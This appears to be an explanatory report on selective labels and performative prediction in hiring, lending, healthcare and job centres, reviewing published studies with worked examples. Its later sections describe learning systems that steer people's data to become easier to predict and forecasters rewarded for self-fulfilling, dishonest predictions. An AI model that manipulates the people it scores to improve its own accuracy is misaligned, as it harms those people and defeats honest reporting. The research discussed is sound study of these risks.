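*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020) provides the best evidence on exploration in hiring. It uses 88,666 applications submitted to a Fortune 500 company from January 2016 to April 2019, for jobs in fields such as consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés alone, and only about one in ten interviews led to a hire.

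Li and colleagues compared the recruiters' choices with those of two algorithms. Both estimated the chance that the company would hire an applicant if it interviewed her. The first, a standard supervised-learning model, picked the people with the highest estimates. The second added the upper-confidence-bound bonus to each estimate before picking. Both started from the 2016 and 2017 data, then worked through the later applications in rounds of 100, retraining after each round. Each algorithm selected as many people as the recruiters had.

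| | Recruiters | Standard model | Model with exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of those selected | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Share of those selected who would be hired (estimated for the models) | 10% | 32% | 27% |

The researchers did not instruct the exploring model to increase diversity. It gave Black and Hispanic applicants slightly larger bonuses on average because their features, including race, were less common in the data. When the researchers removed race, ethnicity and gender from the model, the Black and Hispanic share fell to 14%, still above the recruiters' figure.

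The hire rates in the last row are harder to establish, because the company never interviewed many of the people the algorithms chose. Li and colleagues approached the problem in three ways. First, they looked only at people the company had interviewed. Those with high scores from either algorithm were more likely to be hired, while the recruiters' preferences were almost unrelated to who was hired.

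But recruiters might have been good at rejecting hopeless applicants, who would then be missing from that comparison. So the researchers estimated results for all applicants using *inverse propensity weighting*. If people with a certain background had a one-in-twenty chance of an interview, each one interviewed counts as twenty. This gave the 32% and 27% in the table. The method is reliable only if recruiters did not act on useful information missing from the data, and if every kind of applicant had some chance of an interview. De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that the second condition often fails under selective labels. Li and colleagues estimated that everyone the algorithms chose had some chance of an interview, though that estimate also came from a model.

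The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, which made it possible to test the first condition. Recruiters at the 75th percentile of leniency passed 50% more applicants than those at the 25th. The stricter recruiters did not choose better people, as would be expected if recruiters could spot hidden quality. The random assignment also provided a third estimate, based on borderline applicants who got an interview only because they drew a lenient recruiter. Among these applicants, those with high exploration scores were more likely to be hired than those with low scores, and more likely to be Black or Hispanic.

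If these recruiters saw little that wasn't in the data, one of the conditions for Rambachan and Roth's reversal was not met. That fits with the standard model cutting the Black and Hispanic share by more than half instead of raising it.

The study is strong evidence that a firm can interview a wider range of people without making fewer hires than its recruiters do, but weaker evidence that exploration beats an ordinary model. The ordinary model had the higher estimated hire rate over these 16 months, though the two were about equal by the end. Li and colleagues saw no sign that either algorithm was learning during this period. The algorithms could learn only from people the company had interviewed. If the exploring model chose 50 theatre graduates and the company had interviewed five of them, the model received results for only those five.

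In a simulation where the researchers made Black applicants steadily more likely to be hired, the exploring model detected the improvement much sooner. The research did not test the method in live hiring, and the variables Li and colleagues describe don't include employment gaps.

### Filling in outcomes without new interviews

De-Arteaga and colleagues propose a cheaper way to deal with missing outcomes, which is to trust human experts where they almost always agree. If call workers at a child-abuse hotline consistently screen out a certain kind of call, the model treats those calls as low risk. That is sensible when the agreement reflects expertise. In hiring it could do harm, because recruiters may consistently reject people with long employment gaps without any of them having tested whether those people would do worse in the job. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave shared misconceptions of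 this kind to future work.

A more cautious method, from Valdrighi and colleagues, gives each rejected applicant a lowest and a highest plausible chance of success and trains the model against the least favourable possibilities in that range. In a simulated lending market, the resulting model performed almost as well as one trained with every outcome known. But the method's guarantee depends on the quality of the ranges. For people unlike anyone the firm has accepted, a realistic range might run from 0 to 100%, and only a real trial would narrow it.

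*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) finds a similar limit through statistical analysis. When the human decision-maker had information the algorithm lacks, the data generally support only a range of estimates of how well the algorithm would do.

### Who bears the cost of exploration

The employer pays for more unsuccessful interviews. In the earlier example, the firm gives up on a group after two successes in five interviews. With an upper-confidence-bound rule and the same 50% bar, it would conduct about 92 interviews before giving up on a group whose observed success rate stayed at 40%, and about 55 of those would be failures. The extra interviews are meant to keep the firm from wrongly excluding a group whose true rate is 60%.

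If the number of interviews is fixed, exploration also harms other applicants. The man with the well-established 0.45 loses his place to Petra and may then stay unemployed for longer, which lengthens his own employment gap. Exploration moves some of the harm of rejection from unfamiliar applicants to familiar ones whom the model scores slightly higher.

Exploration can also harm the people the firm selects. Chien and colleagues point out that a borrower who gets a loan at random and defaults ends up with a worse credit record. They also tested a version of random acceptance that favours people with the lowest scores, and warn that it places more of this burden on the applicants most likely to fail. The risk is much smaller for an interview, which takes an unsuccessful applicant perhaps a day, but someone who gives up other options for a job and is dismissed after three months may be worse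 off than before.

Much of the benefit of exploring goes to others. If a firm takes a chance on Petra and she does well, later employers can see that work on her résumé without having taken the risk. Each firm therefore has reason to explore less than would be best for employers and job seekers together. Komiyama and Noda propose subsidizing exploration. They also recommend the Rooney Rule, which requires firms to interview candidates from under-represented groups, as a temporary measure until firms have enough data.

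### When the recorded outcome is itself biased

Exploration supplies missing outcomes, but it can't correct outcomes that people record wrongly. *Hiring as Exploration* counts an applicant as a success if the company hires her, which depends on the judgement of interviewers and managers. If they undervalue people with employment gaps, interviewing more of them will produce more undeserved failures.

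In an example from Chien and colleagues, 70 people in a group of 100 deserve a positive outcome, but the records wrongly show a negative one for 40% of those 70. That leaves only 42 recorded successes, so a model with a 50% threshold rejects the whole group. If the same error affected every new case, exploration would make the firm more confident in the wrong rate. After five cases, the firm might still suspect that the true rate was above 50%, but after a thousand it would be nearly certain that the rate was 42%. The exploration bonus would then be close to zero, and the rejection would appear well founded.

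Li and colleagues acknowledge the problem and claim only that algorithms can improve decisions by the company's own standards. They tried to check their results against later job performance, but only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in their training data had performance ratings. Among people with ratings, those the algorithms scored higher tended to perform better, while those the recruiters preferred tended to perform worse, as judged by their ratings. This is mildly reassuring, but the ratings also came from managers and cover only people who had already passed the interviews.

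Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) that with software, an investigator can at least find out exactly what outcome a model was trained to predict and ask whether that choice was reasonable, provided the law requires firms to keep the records. For a bookkeeper, the firm could count errors found in an audit of her accounts, which depends less on what her manager thought of her employment gap. But the firm would still need to hire some people with gaps to have any of their accounts to audit.

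## Can a low score cause the bad outcome it predicts?

Suppose the haulage firm hires Petra despite her score of 0.39. Her manager has seen the score and spends little time training her, so she makes more errors than she otherwise would have. An audit of her accounts could count those errors correctly and still mislead the firm, and the next model learns that people like Petra make a lot of errors.

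In *outcome performativity*, a person's chance of success depends on the prediction as well as on the person. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, write this chance as *p*(*x*, *ŷ*), where *x* is the person's features and *ŷ* is the prediction. If Petra would succeed 70% of the time after a good prediction and 50% of the time after a bad one, the bad prediction lowers her chance by 20 percentage points. She gets only one prediction, so researchers can't measure this difference from her record alone. They have to give similar people different predictions at random.

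Perdomo and colleagues use a simple example in which the effect depends on the size of the score:

chance of success = ½ + *μx* + *ε*(score − ½).

Here *x* is a trait that equals 1 or −1, *μ* is the effect of the trait, and *ε* is the strength of the prediction's effect. If *μ* is 0.1 and *ε* is 0.3, a person with *x* = −1 would succeed 40% of the time if nobody reacted to her score. A score of 0.40 is accurate until people act on it, when her chance falls to 37%. A score of 0.20, which is far too low, reduces her chance to 31%. That is closer to the score than 40% is, so acting on a bad prediction can make it look more accurate even though it is still wrong.

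### Cashiers and their managers

The best workplace evidence comes from supermarket checkouts. *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Glover, Pallais and Pariente, 2017) studied 204 new cashiers on six-month contracts in 34 stores of a French chain. The cashiers worked under different managers on different days. Unlike longer-serving staff, they could not ask for particular shifts, and a computer program set their schedules to meet expected demand. Because the cashiers did not choose their managers, the researchers could compare the same cashier's work under different ones.

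French law forbids asking people about their ethnicity, so specialists classified the cashiers by name. About 28% had North African or sub-Saharan African names. The researchers measured managers' bias with an implicit association test, in which managers sorted French and North African names, and words such as "reliable" and "incompetent", to the left or right of a screen as fast as they could. In one round, the North African names went on the same side as the negative words, and in another the French names did. Managers who were faster in the first of these rounds than in the second scored as more biased. By the usual cut-offs, 66% of managers showed moderate to severe bias.

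The table shows the estimated effect of working under a manager whose bias score was one standard deviation higher, for minority cashiers relative to other cashiers.

| Measure | Average, all new cashiers | Effect on minority cashiers |
|---|---|---|
| Absence | 1.6% of days | 1 percentage point higher |
| Time at work, when present | Almost exactly as scheduled | 3.3 minutes less |
| Items scanned per minute | 18.5 | 0.28 fewer |
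| Time between customers | 28.7 seconds | 1.2 seconds longer |

The effect on absence is large compared with the average, and repeated absence was one of the few grounds for dismissing a new cashier. The effects on speed are small. Most of the lost time came from minority cashiers staying less often after their shifts ended, possibly because biased managers didn't ask them to. Glover and colleagues estimate that removing manager bias would have raised minority cashiers' pay by 2.5%.

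Glover and colleagues conclude that biased managers probably interacted less with minority cashiers, who then put in less effort. In a later survey, minority cashiers were less likely to remember biased managers, and cashiers in general had worked better under managers they remembered. Minority cashiers did not report that biased managers disliked them or gave them worse registers, so open hostility does not seem to explain the results. Only half of the cashiers the researchers tried to survey responded, so this explanation is less certain than the effects on performance.

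The managers took the test an average of 17 months after the period studied, so the researchers can't fully rule out that the managers became biased partly because minority cashiers had worked badly for them. But scores on such tests vary a good deal from one sitting to the next, which probably makes the estimated effects too small.

These managers were not acting on a score, but the study matters for any model that learns from performance data. The tills recorded scanning speed correctly, but a model trained on those records without information about the managers would count a cashier's slow days under biased managers against the cashier. Replacing managers' ratings with objective measures removes the bias in the ratings, but not the effect of managers' behaviour on the work itself.

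Comparing averages would not reveal the problem either. Minority and majority cashiers performed about equally well overall. The average minority cashier was at the 53rd percentile overall, but at the 79th on days with unbiased managers. Glover and colleagues suggest that the chain set a higher bar for minority applicants because it expected them to perform worse under its existing managers. If so, stricter hiring made the minority cashiers a stronger group, as in Rambachan and Roth's theory, and this roughly offset the output lost to biased management. A model trained on the totals could detect no difference between the groups and miss both effects.

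The study doesn't follow the loop to its end, because the researchers had no data on which cashiers got a second contract.

### Loans and credit reports

A high interest rate can cause default by making the payments too large. Suppose someone borrows €10,000 over three years and can spare €340 a month. At 8% interest, the monthly payment is about €313, and she can repay. If the bank thinks she is risky and charges 20%, the payment is about €372, and she can't. The bank then records that a borrower it considered risky has defaulted.

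Ordinary lending data can't easily show whether expensive loans cause defaults, because people who accept them may be riskier to begin with. To separate the two explanations, Karlan and Zinman (2009), in *Observing Unobservables*, worked with a South African lender that mailed 58,000 loan offers at randomly chosen rates. The lender then surprised some of those who accepted with a lower rate, so borrowers who had accepted the same offer could end up with different rates by chance. Some were also unexpectedly promised cheaper future loans if they repaid. Karlan and Zinman found strong evidence that loan terms affect repayment, and roughly estimated that borrowers' responses to incentives accounted for 13% to 21% of defaults. That estimate includes responses to the promise of future loans, so it doesn't measure the effect of the interest rate alone.

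Bad credit could also feed back through the job market. Someone loses her job and misses loan payments. An employer sees the missed payments on her credit report and rejects her, so she stays out of work and misses more payments. The lender's prediction of default would then come true partly because the employer rejected her.

The main American study, *Bad Credit, No Problem?* (2020) by Will Dobbie and co-authors, found little sign of this. Credit bureaus remove Chapter 13 personal bankruptcies from people's reports after seven years and Chapter 7 bankruptcies after ten. The study used this difference to compare how the two groups' finances and jobs changed over time. When a bankruptcy was removed, the person's credit score jumped, and borrowing on credit cards and mortgages rose. Employment and earnings did not change, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out large effects. Dobbie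 and co-authors suggest that lenders rely mainly on credit reports, whereas employers have many other ways to judge an applicant.

*The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information* (Marieke Bos, Emily Breza and Andres Liberman, 2018) uses a change in how long Swedish credit bureaus kept records of past defaults. It estimates that one more year with a default on record lowered employment by 3 percentage points and annual earnings by about $1,000.

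The two studies may both be right about the people they cover. The American bankruptcies were at least seven years old, and by then many of the people affected would have found employers who didn't check or didn't mind. A recent default could do more damage, particularly to someone looking for work just after it appears. There is fairly good evidence that lending decisions change outcomes, but the part of the loop that involves employers is unproven in the United States.

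### Accurate predictions and worse care

Health care provides the clearest examples of predictions that do harm and still look accurate. van Amsterdam and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has unpleasant side effects, so the hospital decides to reserve it for those likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the hospital now withholds it from the patients who would benefit.

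Suppose the two groups are the same size, and 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours survive six months whether or not they have radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive with radiotherapy and 20% without.

| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survival, slow-growing tumours | 60% | 60% |
| Six-month survival, fast-growing tumours | 40% | 20% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

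Under the new policy, 20 more of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours die within six months. The policy has widened the difference in survival between the groups, so the model's AUC, which measures how well it ranks survivors above those who die, improves. The policy would therefore look successful to anyone who judged it by AUC.

Another common check is for *calibration*, meaning that 40% of the people given a 40% chance of survival do survive. The model would fail this check here, since only 20% of the second group now survive. But a hospital might conclude that the model was out of date and retrain it. The new model would predict 20%, and the mismatch, which was the only visible sign of harm, would disappear.

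van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a related result that sounds odd at first. If a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then using it has made no difference to patients' outcomes. Either the doctors treated everyone as before, or they changed treatment only where treatment has no effect. If the purpose of a model is to improve care, perfect calibration throughout is therefore a bad sign. The proof covers a simple case, with two groups of patients and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one.

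Retraining can increase the harm. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) examines a model that predicts which intensive-care patients will die. If the model wrongly flags a patient who would have survived and doctors switch her to palliative care, her death enters the records as a correct prediction. Wrongly predicting survival has no such effect, because a patient whom doctors cannot save still dies. The model's errors can therefore only add deaths to the data used for retraining.

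Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients will die whatever happens, and the model wrongly flags 20% of the other 900. If doctors follow every flag and all 180 of these patients die, the records show 280 deaths instead of 100. A model retrained on these records will predict far more deaths. If doctors follow only half the wrong flags, the records show 190 deaths.

Adam and colleagues simulated this process with records of about 31,000 intensive-care stays, changing the recorded outcome to death for each survivor whom the model wrongly flagged. The model started with a false positive rate of 20%, meaning that it flagged a fifth of the patients who would survive. After each update, they reset the threshold to keep the rate at 20% as measured on the accumulated records. The true rate kept rising anyway, because those records now counted some potential survivors as deaths. In one of their models the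 AUC hardly changed, because the model still ranked patients in much the same order while the line between "will live" and "will die" shifted.

Retraining on only the latest year's data was among the worst options, although it can be a good way to adapt to changes that the model didn't cause. When Adam and colleagues assumed that doctors sometimes ignored the model, false positives grew more slowly. They also tried having doctors trust the model less as its errors increased, which helped with one type of model but not another.

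The starting error rate matters too. A follow-up paper, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), compared two ways of choosing the threshold. Choosing the threshold that maximised a standard accuracy measure at the outset produced a false positive rate of 19%. A more cautious threshold produced a rate of 9%, and the model using it was usually more accurate after a few years of updates.

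Both papers describe a worst case in which every wrong flag that doctors follow leads to a death. They show how the loop could work but don't measure how many patients it has harmed.

The best evidence from a model in use concerns alerts that prevent the predicted event. CHARTwatch, a system that St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto introduced in 2020, warns staff when a patient on a medical ward is likely to deteriorate. If they respond in time and the patient recovers, the records show a warning with no bad outcome, and retraining on those records lowers the model's risk estimates for similar patients. For *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (2025), Colacci, Adam and colleagues surveyed clinicians and reviewed patients' charts for 100 consecutive alerts, then used the results to simulate retraining. In the scenario closest to what they observed,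 alerts averted the outcome about 10% of the time. They estimated that each round of retraining would change the AUC by less than 2%, but that the changes would add up.

### Scores that bring help

As with the agency that either withholds training or offers it, the direction of the effect depends on how people use the score. A rough calculation gives its size as well:

change in the chance of success = change in the chance of getting help × effect of the help.

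Suppose a training course raises a job seeker's chance of finding work by 10 percentage points. A low score lowers her chance of work by 4 points if it makes her 40 points less likely to get a place on the course, and raises it by 4 points if it makes her 40 points more likely to get one. If the course doesn't help her find work, the score makes no difference, however accurate it is.

In hospitals, a bad score often leads to help. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) notes that clinicians are more likely to give preventive treatment to patients whom an algorithm rates as high-risk.

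A bad score can lead to someone getting help or losing it, so rising accuracy can be good or bad news, depending on who gets help and what happened before the model was introduced. The table adapts results by van Amsterdam and colleagues for the same simple two-group case.

| Who gets help under the model | Who got help before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with good prospects | Everyone | The model did harm | The model did good |
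| People with good prospects | No one | The model did good | The model did harm |
| People with poor prospects | No one | The model did harm | The model did good |
| People with poor prospects | Everyone | The model did good | The model did harm |

The radiotherapy example is in the first row, and a job centre that starts offering training to people at high risk of long-term unemployment is in the third. If the training works, outcomes for the high-risk and low-risk groups become more similar and the model's AUC falls. A manager who withdrew the model because its AUC fell would be ending a programme that worked.

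Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, studied the job-centre case using German administrative records. They predicted which of 41,585 people who lost their jobs in 2012 would stay unemployed, then simulated training those at highest risk. As the share who got training rose from 1% to 50%, the mathematical guarantee on how well the model would work for the rest of the country weakened. They describe this as a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. When a job centre helps more of its clients, it learns less about how people fare without help.

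They also identify a worst case for pilot schemes, in which the people in the pilot behave as the model predicts but the wider population does the opposite. The model would then look most accurate just before the agency expanded its use.

For simplicity, the simulation assumed that every trainee who would otherwise have stayed unemployed found a job, so it isn't evidence that training helps. A real course would have a smaller effect on both people and predictions, and a course that kept people from applying for jobs could make a prediction of unemployment come true.

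Agencies don't always direct help to those with the worst scores. In *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (2020), Doris Allhutter and co-authors examined the Austrian employment service's plan to sort people into groups with high, middling and low prospects, and to concentrate support on the middle group. Under such a plan, a slightly lower score brings more support to someone who would otherwise have just made the top group, but takes support away from someone at the bottom of the middle group. If the support works, scoring people one point too low could make the predicted bad outcome less likely for the first person and more likely for the second.

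Some schools use early-warning systems to identify students at risk of dropping out and help them graduate, so a low score is meant to prevent the outcome it predicts. Juan Perdomo and co-authors evaluated Wisconsin's system with nearly a decade of data in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023). The system ranked students accurately by their risk of dropping out. It may have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but the researchers couldn't reliably rule out that it had no effect.

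Accurate scores were evidently not enough to produce a large improvement. Schools may not have given flagged students much extra help, or the help may not have worked well. Perdomo and co-authors also argue that the state could have directed help just as efficiently without individual scores, using only information about schools and districts, because dropout risk depended so heavily on students' surroundings.

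## Where does a screener end up when it is retrained on its own results?

Suppose the haulage firm's managers give every low-scoring recruit as little training as Petra got, and the firm retrains its model once a year on how the latest recruits did. The new scores change how managers treat the next recruits, whose results go into the next model. After enough rounds, the models might stop changing, swing back and forth or move to an extreme.

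Perdomo and colleagues set out a theory for working out which of these happens. Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and let ℓ(*z*; θ) be the model's error on one person's record *z*. The *distribution map* D(θ) gives the data that people produce when the firm uses model θ. *Performative risk* is the model's average error on those data:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(*z*; θ) over records *z* from D(θ).

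The model appears twice in this formula because it both makes the predictions and affects the data the firm uses to judge them. In ordinary machine learning, the data stay the same whichever model the firm picks.

*Repeated risk minimisation* is the formal name for retraining again and again on the latest data:

θ(next) = the model with the lowest average error on D(θ(current)).

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on its own results returns the same model. The *performative optimum* is the model with the lowest performative risk. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, since the firm never finds a reason in the model's data to change it, even if another model would make smaller errors. The firm can check for stability by refitting the model on its current data. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that to check for the optimum, the firm would have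 to know what data every other possible model would have produced.

### Two groups of bookkeepers

Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with their formula in which a person's chance of success depends partly on her score. Suppose half of the haulage firm's recruits have long employment gaps (*x* = −1) and half do not (*x* = 1). The model gives each recruit a score of ½ + θ*x*, so its one parameter sets how far apart the two groups' scores are. A recruit's chance of success is

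½ + *μx* + *ε*θ*x*.

In this example, the effect of the trait is *μ* = 0.2 and the managers' reaction is *ε* = 0.25. If every recruit had a score of 50%, managers would treat them all alike, and 30% of recruits with gaps would succeed.

The firm fits its first model to those results and scores people with gaps at 30%. Managers react to the low scores, so only 25% of these people succeed. The firm retrains the model and scores the next recruits with gaps at 25%, and their success rate falls again. Each new θ is 0.2 plus a quarter of the previous one.

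| Model | θ | Score for people with gaps | Their success rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same score for everyone | 0 | 50% | 30% | 0.250 |
| First retraining | 0.2 | 30% | 25% | 0.190 |
| Second | 0.25 | 25% | 23.8% | 0.181 |
| Third | 0.2625 | 23.8% | 23.4% | 0.179 |
| Stable model | 0.267 | 23.3% | 23.3% | 0.179 |
| Performative optimum | 0.4 | 10% | 20% | 0.170 |

The stable model is perfectly calibrated. It predicts that 23.3% of people with gaps will succeed, and 23.3% do. It has also lowered their success rate from 30% to 23.3% and raised the other group's from 70% to 76.7%.

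The optimum is worse still for people with gaps. It gives them a score of 10%, and 20% of them succeed. The score is wrong by 10 points, yet the total error is lower, because squared error has two parts:

(success rate − score)² + success rate × (1 − success rate).

The second part comes from chance, which no score can remove. It is largest when half of a group succeeds and shrinks as the success rate approaches 0 or 100%. The two parts are 0 and 0.179 at the stable model, and 0.01 and 0.16 at the optimum. The score is slightly wrong at the optimum because an extreme score makes the outcome easier to predict.

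A stable or accurate screener can therefore be bad for applicants. In the table, people with gaps do best under the least accurate model.

If managers gave extra help to people with low scores, the effect would reverse. With *ε* at −0.25, the stable model scores people with gaps at 34%, and 34% succeed, up from 30%. The optimum scores them at 36.7%, and 33.3% succeed. The optimum is again worse for them, this time because managers give slightly less help to people with slightly higher scores.

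### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

*ε* < *γ* ÷ *β*.

Here *ε* is the *sensitivity* of the data, or how far they can move for each unit of change in the model. This movement is measured by the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into another. *γ* measures the *strong convexity* of the error, or how sharply it rises as the model moves away from the best fit. *β* measures *smoothness* and limits how much a small change in the data can alter the slope of the error.

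The condition compares two forces. A sharply curved error ties each new model closely to the data, while feedback moves the data whenever the model changes. If the first force is stronger, each round brings the model closer to the stable one:

distance after *t* rounds ≤ (*εβ* ÷ *γ*)ᵗ × starting distance.

In the bookkeepers' case *γ* and *β* are both 2, so each round leaves a quarter of the previous distance to the stable value. Five rounds bring θ within 0.001 of it. If the ratio were 0.9, the formula would guarantee that closeness only after 54 rounds, or 54 years for a firm that retrains annually, so the firm could replace the screener while it was still far from the stable model.

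The guarantee is weaker with finite data. It requires sensitivity below half the previous limit and a sample size that grows exponentially with the number of features, and it ensures only that the models will end up near the stable one. Real data may behave better than this worst case.

Perdomo and colleagues tested the theory on credit records of 18,357 people. They assumed that applicants would adjust three of ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, to improve their scores. The model settled within a few rounds of retraining when they made this reaction weak, but never settled when they made it strong. The records were real but the reaction was simulated, so the test shows that the mathematics works, but not how strongly real applicants react.

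### When it does not settle

Retraining can fail if any one of the three conditions is missing. In one of the paper's examples, the error is convex but not strongly convex, and it has no curvature to keep successive models close together. The best fit is always at one end of the permitted range, so the models jump back and forth between 1 and −1, however weak the feedback is.

In another example, people's response to the prediction jumps suddenly at a threshold. Suppose a job centre makes one prediction for all its clients, the chance that they will stay unemployed, and gives everyone a training course if it is 50% or more. Clients find work only if they take the course, and the course always works. A prediction of 100% therefore leads to full employment, so the retrained model predicts 0%. The centre then cancels the courses, everyone stays unemployed and the next model predicts 100% again.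 No stable model exists, and with yearly retraining, clients get help only every other year. The performative optimum is to predict 50% every year, which is always wrong because it triggers the courses and everyone finds work.

Now suppose the centre gives the course only to people whose predicted chance of unemployment is below 50%. If it predicts 0% for everyone, they all get the course and find work, whereas if it predicts 100%, nobody gets the course or finds work. Both predictions are stable and have no error, so both are performative optima. The centre's starting point determines which one it reaches, and its accuracy figures would be the same in either case.

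Even when retraining converges, the stable model need not be the optimum. Perdomo and colleagues prove a limit on the distance between them:

distance ≤ 2*L*ε ÷ *γ*,

where *L* is the most that the error on one record can change for each unit of change in the record. With weak feedback or a sharply curved error, the two models are close, and so are their errors. For the bookkeepers, if θ can be anything from 0 to ½, the formula allows a distance of up to 0.25, half the whole range. The actual distance is 0.133. The theorem reassures a firm that wants small errors, but it says nothing about how either model affects the people it scores.

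### Rewards for making people predictable

A firm can lower its error by *learning*, which means fitting the current data better, or by *steering*, which means changing people so that they are easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two with an identity. If φ is the current model and θ a new one, then

PR(θ) = error of θ on D(φ) + (error of θ on D(θ) − error of θ on D(φ)).

The first term is learning and the bracketed term is steering. Suppose the haulage firm has reached the stable model and considers switching to the optimum. The optimum's error on the firm's existing records is 0.197, worse than the current model's 0.179. Once managers react to the new scores, the error falls by 0.027 to 0.170. Ordinary retraining never finds this model, because the improvement appears in the firm's data only after the switch.

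That protection can disappear if the firm changes how it trains or selects its models. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied algorithms that change the distribution of their own inputs. They call an incentive *hidden* if causing such a change would improve performance but the training method doesn't lead the algorithm to cause it. In their simplest test, a program predicts two random numbers, each averaging zero, so the best immediate prediction is zero for both. But predicting more than 0.5 for one stops the other from varying in the next round, which makes it easier to predict.

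Programs trained in the ordinary way passed this test and kept predicting values close to zero. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program, periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and varies their settings. With large populations, the programs often made less accurate predictions in the current round that made the next round easier to predict. The measure of success was the same, but the selection step favoured copies that happened to have made their own surroundings more predictable.

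The same happened in a simulated news service. Showing an article raised a reader's interest in its subject, and readers who disliked their recommendations tended to leave. Population-based training improved the recommender's accuracy faster, but it also sped up changes in readers' interests and in the mix of readers. The extra change appeared only once accuracy exceeded about 60%, so it could not be seen in weaker recommenders.

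Krueger and colleagues tried a remedy called *context swapping*, which moves each copy to a different environment at every step so that it doesn't benefit from changes it caused. This worked in the simple tests but failed in the news simulation.

A screening vendor could reproduce this kind of selection without meaning to. For example, it might give ten clients slightly different models and, after a year, copy the most accurate one to all of them. If managers at each client react to the scores, the chosen model will tend to be one that spreads people's scores further apart, because the managers' reactions make its predictions easier to get right. The experiments did not involve employers or job applicants, so this is a risk to check for rather than something researchers have observed in hiring.

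How much a firm gains from steering depends on how much influence it has. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a firm's performative power *P* as the largest average change in people's data that its choice of model could cause. They prove that a firm that trains on existing data has a performative risk at most 4*LP* above the lowest possible. A firm with little power therefore gains little from steering and may as well train on existing data.

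Their theory also covers many firms at once. In the version with equal firms, each person responds to one firm chosen at random, and every firm tries to predict the whole population. If each firm seeks its own optimum, the bookkeepers' example gives these results:

| Firms | θ | Success rate of people with gaps |
|---|---|---|
| One, or several acting as one | 0.40 | 20.0% |
| Two | 0.32 | 22.0% |
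| Ten | 0.276 | 23.1% |
| Very many | 0.267 | 23.3% |

Competition removes the extra harm from steering, but it doesn't restore the 30% rate. With very many firms, none can noticeably affect the population, and each fits the data it sees. Together they still keep the rate for people with gaps at 23.3%. No single firm is responsible for this, and none could correct it by changing its own model. If all the firms bought their scores from one vendor that aimed for accuracy across its clients, the vendor could affect the population as much as a monopoly could.

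### Paying forecasters for accuracy

Economists and statisticians studied a related problem: how to pay human forecasters. A *proper scoring rule* pays a forecaster based on the probability she states and what then happens, so that she expects to earn the most by stating what she believes. One such rule is based on squared error. The guarantee assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) drop that assumption in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. They call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes will happen once she has made it. They show that every strictly proper scoring rule has cases where only one honest forecast exists and a different forecast scores higher. If outcomes depend smoothly but otherwise arbitrarily on the forecast, the highest-scoring forecast is almost never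 honest. In their simulations with a squared-error rule, the highest-scoring forecast was often wrong by more than 5 or 10 percentage points.

One of their examples updates Merton's bank. A newspaper publishes a forecast *p* of the chance of a bank run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The actual chance becomes

*p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

If the newspaper forecasts a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run, the actual chance matches the forecast. If it starts at 55% and keeps replacing its forecast with the chance it has just produced, the forecast drifts down to 10%. If it starts at 65%, the forecast climbs to 90%. But a forecaster paid only for accuracy, measured by squared error, would do best by predicting that a run is certain. That prediction raises the actual chance to 94.6% and gives an expected error of 0.054, compared with 0.09 for a forecast of 10%.

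Better payment rules can help to some extent. For events with two possible outcomes and limited feedback, Oesterheld and colleagues design rules that bring the best-paid forecast as close to honest as one likes, but they prove that their bounds can't guarantee this for three or more outcomes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds that proper rules can reward manipulation, and proposes a simple class of rules that avoids it in a model with audits. Oesterheld and colleagues note that some procedures, including repeated retraining, lead to forecasts that are honest or close to it, because they adjust to the outcomes without rewarding forecasts for changing them. Honest here means only that the forecast comes true, and the haulage firm's stable model is honest in this sense.

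Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, suggest forecasting the outcome under each possible decision. A job centre, for example, would get a client's chance of finding work if she gets a training place and her chance if she doesn't. Publishing these forecasts may change who gets a place, but it doesn't change either chance, as long as the forecasts affect the client only through the decision about training and no unrecorded factor influences both that decision and her chances.

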